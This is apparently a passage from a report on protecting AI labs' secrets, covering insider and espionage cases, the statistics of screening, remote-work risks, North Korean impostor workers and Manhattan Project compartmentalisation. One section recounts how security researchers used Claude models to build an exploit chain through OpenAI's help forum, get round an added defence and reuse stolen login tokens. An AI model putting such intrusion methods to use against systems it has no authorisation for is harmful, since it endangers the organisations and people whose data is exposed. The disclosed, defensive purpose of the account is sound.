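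Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings from meetings he did not attend, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, noted that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

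Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge, illegal interception of conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with espionage or trade-secret theft. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept him in custody, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any bail the court set. On 24 November Tse granted bail of $1 million, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse the bail decision, and a judge was due to hear them on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to begin in January 2027,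 according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

Alfozan would probably have looked like a strong candidate in an ordinary background check. According to his lawyers, he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that his LinkedIn profile also listed a job at Meta. A rule requiring a security clearance would have excluded him as a non-citizen, but it might not have excluded him for much longer, because he had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

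If the prosecution's account is correct, a duty to report foreign approaches might have been more useful than a check at hiring. A clearance holder would normally have to report a close and continuing relationship with a foreign official. But AI engineers receive many job offers, some from governments that invest openly in AI, and an offer alone is not a sign of spying. A reporting rule also would not stop someone who chose not to report.

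### Linwei Ding and staff who leave

Prosecutors proved at trial that Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

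A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage, because evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft did not prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government sanctioned his company and four investment entities in October. China Money Network's report on the sanctions mentioned the espionage conviction but not the acquittal.

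Ding joined Google in 2019, three years before the copying began, so a check at hiring would have found little. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. His motive appears to have been largely commercial, and an employer that watches only for foreign agents could miss an employee who is quietly starting a company.

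Companies also often accuse former employees of taking secrets to domestic rivals. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, who had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served it.

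xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described the conduct of its former employees without showing wrongdoing by OpenAI. The ruling illustrates how hard it is to prove that a new employer wanted a recruit's files and not just their skills.

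California does not enforce most non-compete contracts, so companies there have to use less restrictive measures. British courts may enforce them, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in Britain on full pay for up to a year while they stay away from competitors. A year's delay makes knowledge of a recent training technique much less valuable to a competitor, but it is expensive for the company and frustrating for the researcher.

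A departure interview is a cheaper safeguard. The employer can collect devices, remind the person which projects remain confidential and search for unusual file transfers. The search needs to go back further than the final month, because in Ding's case most of the copying had ended about eight months before he resigned.

### Cleared people who became spies

Government vetting has failed badly too. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled the Nazis to Britain the following year. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had a report from a German consul that he was a communist, but had reason to distrust information from the Nazi government. Britain needed physicists, so it let him join its secret atomic bomb project in 1941, and he began passing information to the Soviet Union that year. When he moved to the American project, the Americans accepted Britain's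 assurance that he was safe, and at Los Alamos he gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet messages that pointed to him.

Fuchs was talented, hard-working and popular with his colleagues, so informal recruiters would have approved of him too. The report about his politics was correct, but officials judged that the project's need for him mattered more.

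In later American cases, vetting failed at different points. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, partly because he was in debt. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and the agency employed her for 16 years before the FBI arrested her. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents with friends on Discord from 2022 until his arrest in 2023, with no foreign government involved. His superiors had reprimanded him for looking at intelligence he did not need, but let him keep his access.

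All three were American citizens. Their cases make it unsafe to assume that a cleared employee is harmless. They don't show how often vetting succeeds, because spies who fail the background check, or never apply for fear of it, rarely become publicly known.

### Why screening produces false alarms

Suppose an organisation hires 1,000 people, two of whom intend to steal its secrets. Its screening catches half of hostile people and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. It would catch one hostile person, miss the other, and flag about 50 of the 998 honest people. Anyone it flags would therefore have only about a one-in-51 chance of being hostile.

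The figures are invented, but the problem is general. When hostile people are rare, even a low error rate among honest people produces many more false alarms than real ones. The next table shows how other screening methods would change the result. The third row assumes that a detailed investigation of everyone flagged identifies 80 percent of the hostile people among them and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the honest ones. The last row assumes that both hostile people apply for the 100 most sensitive jobs and that the organisation screens only those applicants.

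| Method | Hostile people caught, out of 2 | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen for everyone | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The same screen, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| One screen, then a detailed investigation | 0.8 on average | 5 | 14% |
| One screen for the 100 most sensitive jobs | 1 | 5 | 17% |

Concentrating vetting on sensitive jobs works well only if the organisation knows which jobs matter to a spy. Alfozan allegedly targeted a room he had no right to enter, so a list based on official duties could have missed him. A follow-up investigation also lowers the detection rate, because investigators will sometimes clear a spy.

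In 2003 the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for polygraph tests. In its example, an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. Changing the threshold to reduce the false alarms to about 40 would mean catching only two of the spies. The council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

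Organisations can also compare the cost of rejecting honest candidates with the cost of a theft. On the earlier assumptions, a technique that provides a tenth of a year's progress is worth about $110 million to a rival. Suppose the one thief among the 51 flagged people would have stolen such a technique, costing the company as much as the rival gained. Rejecting all 51 would then pay off only if each honest candidate was worth less than about $2.2 million to the company, and some leading researchers are worth far more. Investigating each flagged person carefully might take a week and would cost a small fraction of either sum, so the company should normally question flagged candidates before deciding whether to reject them.

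### Discrimination and lost talent

Nationality is easy to check, but screening by it would exclude many honest researchers. In the case most favourable to the policy, 200 of the 1,000 recruits come from one rival country and both hostile people are among them. Refusing everyone from that country would stop two thieves and exclude 198 honest researchers. That country's intelligence service could then recruit somebody with a different passport, as the Soviet Union did with Ames. Intelligence agencies often start with people who have relatives in their country, so the policy would also alienate the employees most likely to notice the service's approaches.

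In the United States, employers generally may not select people by national origin. They also may not prefer citizens over refugees or, in most cases, recent permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules do not give employers a general exemption from these restrictions. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had placed unnecessary burdens on non-citizen recruits.

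Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal ban. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over undisclosed Chinese connections. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. In a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true percentages could be lower.

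An earlier case shows how much harm one mistake in vetting can do. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist links, which he denied. It held him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missile programme. Historians still disagree about his loyalties in 1950, but the government's treatment of him gave China an expert it might never otherwise have had.

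### Counterintelligence teams

AI companies have begun to hire people to detect spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that most of the salaries for these jobs were between $200,000 and $500,000, based on figures Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking company.

| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
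|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

The figures count hires, so they don't show how many of these people still work there, and "counterintelligence functions" could cover quite different jobs. The increase is still clear, and it began before the arrest at OpenAI, so that case cannot be the only reason.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had encountered applicants with false identities, and that states or competitors might put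 pressure on people after they joined.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach people, which few machine-learning managers do. But their experience comes from organisations where employees have agreed to intrusive checks and can go to prison for leaking. If former officers treat all foreign friendships as suspicious, researchers may stop mentioning them. Staff who raise safety concerns also need to know that an internal risk team will not treat them as potential leakers. A company can reduce both dangers by writing down what the team may monitor and letting someone outside the team hear complaints.

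Senior executives need the same attention as junior researchers. An executive in a relationship with a suspected spy may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time security staff raise concerns. If that executive is the chief executive, a security chief who reports only to them has nobody else to tell, so security chiefs should also be able to go directly to the board.

### A proportionate process

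For most jobs, an organisation can keep recruiting through workshops and friends if it also confirms each candidate's identity, contacts universities and former employers directly, and speaks to at least one referee from outside the candidate's social circle. These basic checks take a few hours per person and would catch many false claims, though probably not a trained spy.

People who will handle the weights or the most valuable methods warrant closer vetting, with their consent. The organisation can ask about outside businesses, foreign government funding, serious financial pressure and close ties to competitors. It should ask everyone the same questions, whatever their nationality, and let them explain any answer that raises concern before it decides. An honest candidate with a large debt may need a loan, or a different role for a year.

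After hiring, the most useful practice is to make it easy for employees to report concerns. They should know whom to tell when a stranger asks odd questions, a foreign official offers them a job or someone threatens their family, and they should expect help when they report it. A yearly conversation about outside interests could have given Google a chance to ask Ding about his start-up, although he might have lied. The organisation also has to limit what any one employee can access, because some hostile people will pass every check.

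An organisation that expects to do classified work should apply for clearances long before it needs them. It will also need useful unclassified work for researchers who are waiting for clearance, and permanent unclassified work for those who can never qualify.

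## Remote work, travel and shared online tools

Organisations must also decide where vetted researchers may work and what equipment they may use. AI researchers often work from home, travel to conferences and keep their notes in online documents, so unpublished results end up in places their employer does not control.

### How distance changes the risk

In an office, one reception desk and one set of locks protect everybody's screens, but an organisation with 300 people working from home depends on 300 front doors and home networks that it has never inspected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that remote staff also lose an informal check. Anyone who controls a colleague's account can pass for that colleague online, and a remote engineer who receives an odd request can't turn to the next desk and ask whether the colleague really sent it.

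Office work has its own security weaknesses. The recorder that OpenAI staff found in September 2026 was in a conference room at headquarters, a risk that a company without a headquarters does not face. Some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The concerns were about access to code, research documents and internal tools, and the company responded that it keeps its sensitive systems protected, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). Requiring staff to work in the office does not fix overly broad access to documents.

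### Homes, hotels and borders

The simplest way for information to leak at home is for somebody else to see the screen. In the San Francisco Bay Area, that person may be a housemate who works for a competitor. Turning the screen away from others, fitting a filter that darkens it from the side and closing the door prevent most of this. Headphones keep others from hearing the remote participants in a call, but not the person wearing them. Co-working spaces are riskier than homes because strangers can sit within sight and earshot for days.

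Personal computers are a bigger problem because the employer can't keep them up to date. In 2022 hackers broke into the home computer of an engineer at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, through an outdated copy of the media program Plex. They recorded the engineer's master password and used it to reach backups of customers' password vaults.

Researchers at conferences have to be careful about hardware as well as conversation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker access sells for as little as $180. They also cite a case, revealed in 2015, in which scientists who had attended a conference in Houston received discs containing both its proceedings and malware.

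An intruder can have time alone with a laptop left in a hotel room. Two researchers at the security company F-Secure began studying hotel locks after somebody stole a colleague's laptop from a locked room without leaving a trace. In 2018 they showed that they could turn an ordinary key card into a master key for a widely used lock system. Disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it does much less against an intruder who alters the machine and leaves it for the owner to unlock.

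Countries often gain access to travellers' devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Border searches of devices are rare in the United States, where officials searched those of about 47,000 travellers in the 2024 fiscal year, out of more than 400 million arrivals. But a spy agency would choose whom to search, so a leading researcher's risk could be much higher than the average. Encryption also helps little where travellers must reveal the password. New Zealand, for example, can fine those who refuse up to NZ$5,000. It is therefore safest to cross a border with a laptop that holds no data.

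Universities ask less of travellers. MIT requires people who travel on its behalf to register their trips, mainly for their own safety, and advises them on protecting their devices abroad. This is reasonable for a group that intends to publish its results, although a stolen login could still expose colleagues' private data.

### Chat, documents and code

Chat and document platforms keep a searchable record of discussions that would once have taken place in a corridor. A thief who gets into an account can read years of these discussions, including ideas that nobody wrote up. Encryption doesn't protect a conversation if the wrong person is in it. In March 2025 the US national security adviser mistakenly added a journalist to a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

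Developers also expose passwords on code-sharing platforms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub, the largest such platform, contain an unprotected secret such as a password or an access key. In 2025 an xAI employee posted a key on GitHub that gave access to unreleased models. A company that scans for such leaks warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

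OpenAI's first publicly known loss of research secrets happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum and took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the police. They also kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

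OpenAI did not believe that the hacker worked for a foreign government. Outsiders can't check this, and nobody has published which details the hacker took. No customer data was stolen, which was a reason not to alarm customers, but the stolen research may still have been valuable.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a second route into OpenAI, which three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI took in the summer of 2026, starting from its public help forum. The forum ran on Discourse, a common discussion program, which used another program to process images. The image program had a flaw that let a malicious image run code. Its developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix.

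The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to write an attack. The attack worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which had an extra defence. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, came out the next day and quickly found a way round the defence.

The researchers found login tokens, strings that prove a user has already signed in, on the forum's server. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI staff. 张 reports in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, that the researchers could read files in the company's main code repository through those accounts. People familiar with the matter said the repository held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no model weights. OpenAI said its review of GitHub had found only limited reading of private repository data and code changes. Deutscher dates these events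 to June, and 张 to July.

Hacktron's team had no hostile intent. They reported the flaws, proved their access with a harmless suggested edit and stopped. The operation took less than 72 hours, OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after the report, and the team received $6,500, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). Three people working for three days is less effort than RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker (OC2). One good training technique could be worth far more to a rival than the bounty, so a less honest team would have had good reason to keep the flaws secret and explore further.

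OpenAI had already dealt with another intrusion in May 2026, after attackers put malicious code into TanStack, a set of open-source software tools. The code infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property. The company was introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but had not yet applied them to these two devices. The affected repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask all its Mac users to update their apps.

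Suppliers are another weak point. In November 2025 an attacker stole the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, which analysed website traffic for OpenAI. The stolen data included no research secrets, but such a list helps an attacker write convincing phishing emails.

### Remote employees with false identities

Some people get remote jobs using a false identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains staff to recognise online fraud, found that it had hired a North Korean worker. It had interviewed him four times by video, run a background check and compared his face with the photo on his application. According to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024), he had stolen an American's identity and used AI tools to alter a stock photo. KnowBe4's security team noticed suspicious activity soon after he started.

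North Korea runs such schemes on a large scale. The security company CrowdStrike reported that more than 320 companies hired North Korean workers in the year to mid-2025, an increase of 220 percent (Fortune, 2025). CrowdStrike sells protection against these workers, and part of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic has said it encountered applicants with false identities, but none of the published cases described here involves a frontier lab.

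The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) explains how North Korean IT workers hide their location. The employer posts a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper plugs it in. The worker then controls it from abroad, using remote-desktop software or a small device that sends the screen, keyboard and mouse signals over the internet. To the employer, the laptop appears to be in an ordinary American home. These "laptop farms" used to hold many machines, but the workers now spread them over more homes so that one police raid does less damage.

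Some helpers also defeat identity checks by appearing on camera in interviews, taking drug tests or giving fingerprints in the worker's place. In *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated one group that also used AI in interviews.

Most of the workers want to earn money for their government, but they are dangerous to a research organisation even if they never intend to steal. According to the FBI, most of them must record their screens so that their managers can track their work. If one of them joined an AI lab and opened a document about a new training method, the recording would show it.

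Activity logs and identity documents can also expose North Korean fake workers. The security company Huntress examined three suspicious healthcare employees who claimed to be Chinese. Six months of logs showed that all three connected through services that hide a user's location. Less than half of their activity fell within expected working hours, and it peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time. In another case, two new employees sent photos of identity cards with the same scratches, because both had photographed the same card, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026).

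The FBI warns that no single sign of an impostor is reliable. In an invented example, one remote employee in 1,000 is an impostor. Ninety percent of impostors and 20 percent of honest staff hide their location, and 80 percent of impostors and 10 percent of honest staff keep odd hours. An employee who does both has only about a 3.5 percent chance of being an impostor. If the laptop's log also shows a remote-control device, which half of impostors and one in 200 honest employees use, the chance rises to 78 percent. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which is too optimistic, because an honest employee who is visiting family in Asia may well both hide their location and work at night.

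### Accredited rooms and RAND's steps

Classified research avoids many of these problems by keeping the work in accredited rooms. American standards for the most sensitive rooms cover walls, soundproofing, locks and alarms, and ban phones from them because a hacked phone can act as a microphone. Confining work to these rooms can be very inconvenient. During the 2020 pandemic, American intelligence agencies had to bring people in by shifts because most could not work from home.

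Accredited rooms do not protect material that people take out of them. Nghia Pho, a developer at the NSA, took classified files home for about five years and kept them on a computer that ran Russian-made antivirus software. He told the court he had wanted to work extra hours to win a promotion. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. An employer that bans remote work therefore has to give people enough time and equipment to finish their work on site.

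Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tighten the rules in steps. At ISL3, a company's staff may still work from home, but not on their own computers, even if they connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the company's systems.

| Level | Devices and communication | Place of work | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Encrypted, centrally managed devices; no sensitive results in personal email or unmanaged chat apps | No specific limit | No specific limit |
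| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research; USB drives only by exception; limits on screenshots and copying | Clean desks, and screens hidden from windows | No specific limit |
| ISL4 | No insights on personal phones, even in encrypted apps; no personal devices in secure areas | A few approved, fixed office sites | Advance approval, above all for high-risk countries |
| ISL5 | No discussion of insights outside approved areas | Secure company premises only, possibly with housing on site | Security review and senior approval; some trips forbidden |

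Most home working ends at ISL4, which calls for fixed offices that meet physical, network and monitoring standards. A spare bedroom would be hard to approve, and hotels and co-working desks do not qualify. At ISL5, the most sensitive rooms must meet the government's own standards.

Experts in RAND's study disagreed about whether such measures were worth their cost, although those who wanted them generally accepted that the cost was high. An organisation can apply different security levels to different staff. For example, it could ask the ten people who know its best training method to work at an ISL4 site and let the rest work from home on managed laptops. This protects the method only if the ten also keep it out of company-wide chat channels.

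### Groups that exist only online

Some AI research groups have never had an office. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that began on Discord in 2020, did much of its early planning in channels that anyone could join, and some contributors used pseudonyms. Its members collected the Pile, a set of more than 800 gigabytes of training text, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights.

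A volunteer group such as EleutherAI can withhold a model's weights until release, because only the few members who run the training need a login for the computers. Members can also talk in private channels. But the group cannot keep an idea secret after someone posts it in a public channel, or find out who read it. Volunteers are also hard to sue, since they have no employment contract and their legal names may be unknown. These limits did EleutherAI little harm because it meant to publish its main results, and open channels helped it find contributors.

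Any member of a private channel can leak what is shared there. Jack Teixeira shared classified documents on an invitation-only Discord server, and other users spread them further. Sending model weights to remote collaborators carries the same risk. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. A group that wants outsiders to test a model can keep the weights on its own server and let the testers query the model remotely.

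### What remote work does to research

The evidence on research output is mixed. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed about 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents, and found that teams spread over several places were less likely to produce breakthroughs. Members of remote teams were more likely to share technical work, but less likely to develop the idea together, than members of teams in one place. The teams chose how to work, so distance may not be the whole cause. Most of the data also come from before video calls were common.

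Some experimental evidence suggests that meeting in person helps at the start of a project. Brucks and Levav (2022) asked pairs of people to invent uses for a product, such as a frisbee. Pairs who met in person thought of about 17 ideas on average, compared with 15 for pairs on video, but the video pairs were no worse at choosing the best idea. This task is very different from designing a neural network, but they found a similar effect among engineers at a telecommunications company.

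Home working can also help an employer keep its staff. In an experiment with about 1,600 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, those who could work from home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews were no worse. When fewer people quit, fewer leave with knowledge of secrets. Fully remote work lets an organisation hire people who can't move or get a visa, an advantage that these experiments don't measure.

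Travel bans can also reduce useful collaboration. When a hurricane cancelled a large political science conference in 2012, people who had planned to attend became about 16 percent less likely to write a paper together later. A company that wants its researchers to keep their work confidential would benefit from preventing some conversations at conferences.

Together, these results favour a compromise for sensitive projects. A team can meet in a secure office while it works out its main idea, then do more of the routine engineering from home. But engineers at home still need to know the idea, so it is no safer than the least protected home where someone uses it.

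### Choosing controls

Each control below stops a particular kind of attack, and each can fail without anyone noticing unless somebody looks for the signs.

| Control | What it stops | What can defeat it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop | Outdated software, unapproved programs, loss of files on a stolen machine | Missing settings, or a phone camera pointed at the screen | A device that has missed updates, or a login from an unregistered one |
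| Hardware login key | Phishing and stolen passwords | Theft of a token after login | The same session on two devices |
| Regional access limits | Logins from countries where no one works | A VPN or a laptop farm | Working hours that don't fit the stated location |
| In-person identity check | Fake photos and altered video | A paid stand-in | A different face or voice on later calls |
| Empty travel laptop | Theft and border searches | A researcher who copies files to it | Research files on the machine after the trip |

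Hardware keys have the best record against phishing. A key is a small device that checks a website's address before responding, so a password stolen through a fake login page isn't enough to log in. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring keys in early 2017. In August 2022, employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, received similar phishing messages. Attackers got into Twilio's systems. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the employees' keys.

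Hacktron's researchers took tokens that the system had issued after login, so a security key would not have stopped them. An organisation can reduce the risk of token theft by making tokens expire quickly, tying each one to a single device and keeping public forums on a separate login system from internal code. The TanStack case shows why organisations should also count the managed laptops that lack the current settings. A company can block those laptops until they are updated, though this will sometimes lock out a legitimate researcher before a deadline.

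Limiting access by region is inexpensive but easy to get round, and it inconveniences staff who travel. It is most useful for prompting questions. If an employee's laptop never leaves Ohio but its user is always busiest at midnight, a manager can ask why before assuming wrongdoing.

An organisation can ask remote hires to collect their laptop in person, show a passport and spend their first week with the team. A paid stand-in might be able to collect the laptop but would struggle through a week of technical discussion. Later visits, perhaps twice a year, make it harder for the employee to hand the job to someone else. Flights and hotels might cost a few thousand dollars per employee each year, which is too much for many volunteer groups. These groups can still buy two hardware keys, from about $30 each, for each person with access to their servers, and keep their most sensitive information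 out of the group chat.

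## Limiting who knows what inside the organisation

An employee who has passed every check and works on a secure laptop can still leak whatever they know. Organisations limit the damage by dividing their secrets into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see it. This is awkward for research, because good ideas often come from combining what different people know. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented large-scale attempt to manage this problem.

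### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each person to know everything their job required "and nothing else". His security officers wrote this need-to-know rule into the project's regulations, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. Where possible, staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's tasks.

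Groves applied the idea to factories as well as laboratories. Officials split up the blueprints of production plants so that no single reader learned much about the whole. They told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and they divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At the Tennessee plant that separated uranium with magnets, they gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

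Scientists at different sites exchanged results under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves made an agreement with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research in Chicago. It allowed the two laboratories to share only information that helped the work at both, named the people who could take part, and excluded details of production reactors, weapons and schedules. To discuss the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

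Groves believed compartments also improved efficiency, because they made people concentrate on their own jobs. That is plausible for a machine operator, but less so for a scientist who doesn't yet know which facts will matter.

### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside Los Alamos and accepted tight controls on its contact with the outside world. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he let people read secret documents if this would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, but he urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still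 banned discussion of production schedules, although the laboratory needed the schedules for its own planning.

In return, the scientists worked and lived behind separate fences. Censors read their private mail from December 1943, and until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. The Nuclear Museum describes the openness as an exception for top scientists, kept "inside the fence". An AI company that copied only the colloquium would be adopting the openness without the restrictions that accompanied it.

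Keeping technicians uninformed probably slowed some of the work. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that nobody had told the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines what the numbers were for. They had completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they completed nine in three months, partly by inventing better methods. Feynman had also just taken over the group, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup.

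### What the compartments cost

The physicist Leo Szilard made the most serious complaint about speed in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), where he prepared his case for Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator. From the autumn of 1940, officials had stopped groups working on uranium from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey worked on separating the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that the separated light form would make a small bomb possible. The American government learned this in the middle of 1941 from Britain, where physicists had been free to discuss both subjects together.

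After the war, Szilard told Congress that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". That figure is a guess by a determined critic of the policy, and his example dates from about two years before Groves took charge. He was also too pessimistic elsewhere in the memo, where he gave the main plutonium reactors and one of the uranium plants about an even chance of working, and both worked. But his account of how the mistake happened is still convincing. Neither group knew that a fact was missing, so neither could ask for it.

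Other scientists complained too. Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere, and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded after the war that the army had needed to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

A delay in a laboratory did not necessarily delay the bomb. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) pointed out that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical parts of the project. Los Alamos had finished designing the uranium bomb by early 1945 but had to wait until the summer for enough uranium. That bomb might have been ready sooner with a better way of separating uranium, but not with more discussion among its designers.

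Compartmentalisation also kept physicists who understood the risk of an accidental chain reaction from learning how the Tennessee site stored its uranium. When the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè visited the site, he found staff storing enriched uranium in solution, unaware that water greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. Feynman said that Oppenheimer sent him to explain the physics so that the staff could store the material safely.

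Despite its secrecy, the Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, but the National Counterintelligence Center also counts about 100 cases of espionage. Investigators found no German or Japanese spying. The Soviet Union got its most useful information from Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied without knowing about each other. Los Alamos was the project's most open laboratory, as supporters of compartmentalisation would expect, but it would have attracted spies whatever its rules because scientists designed the bomb there.

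### RAND's steps

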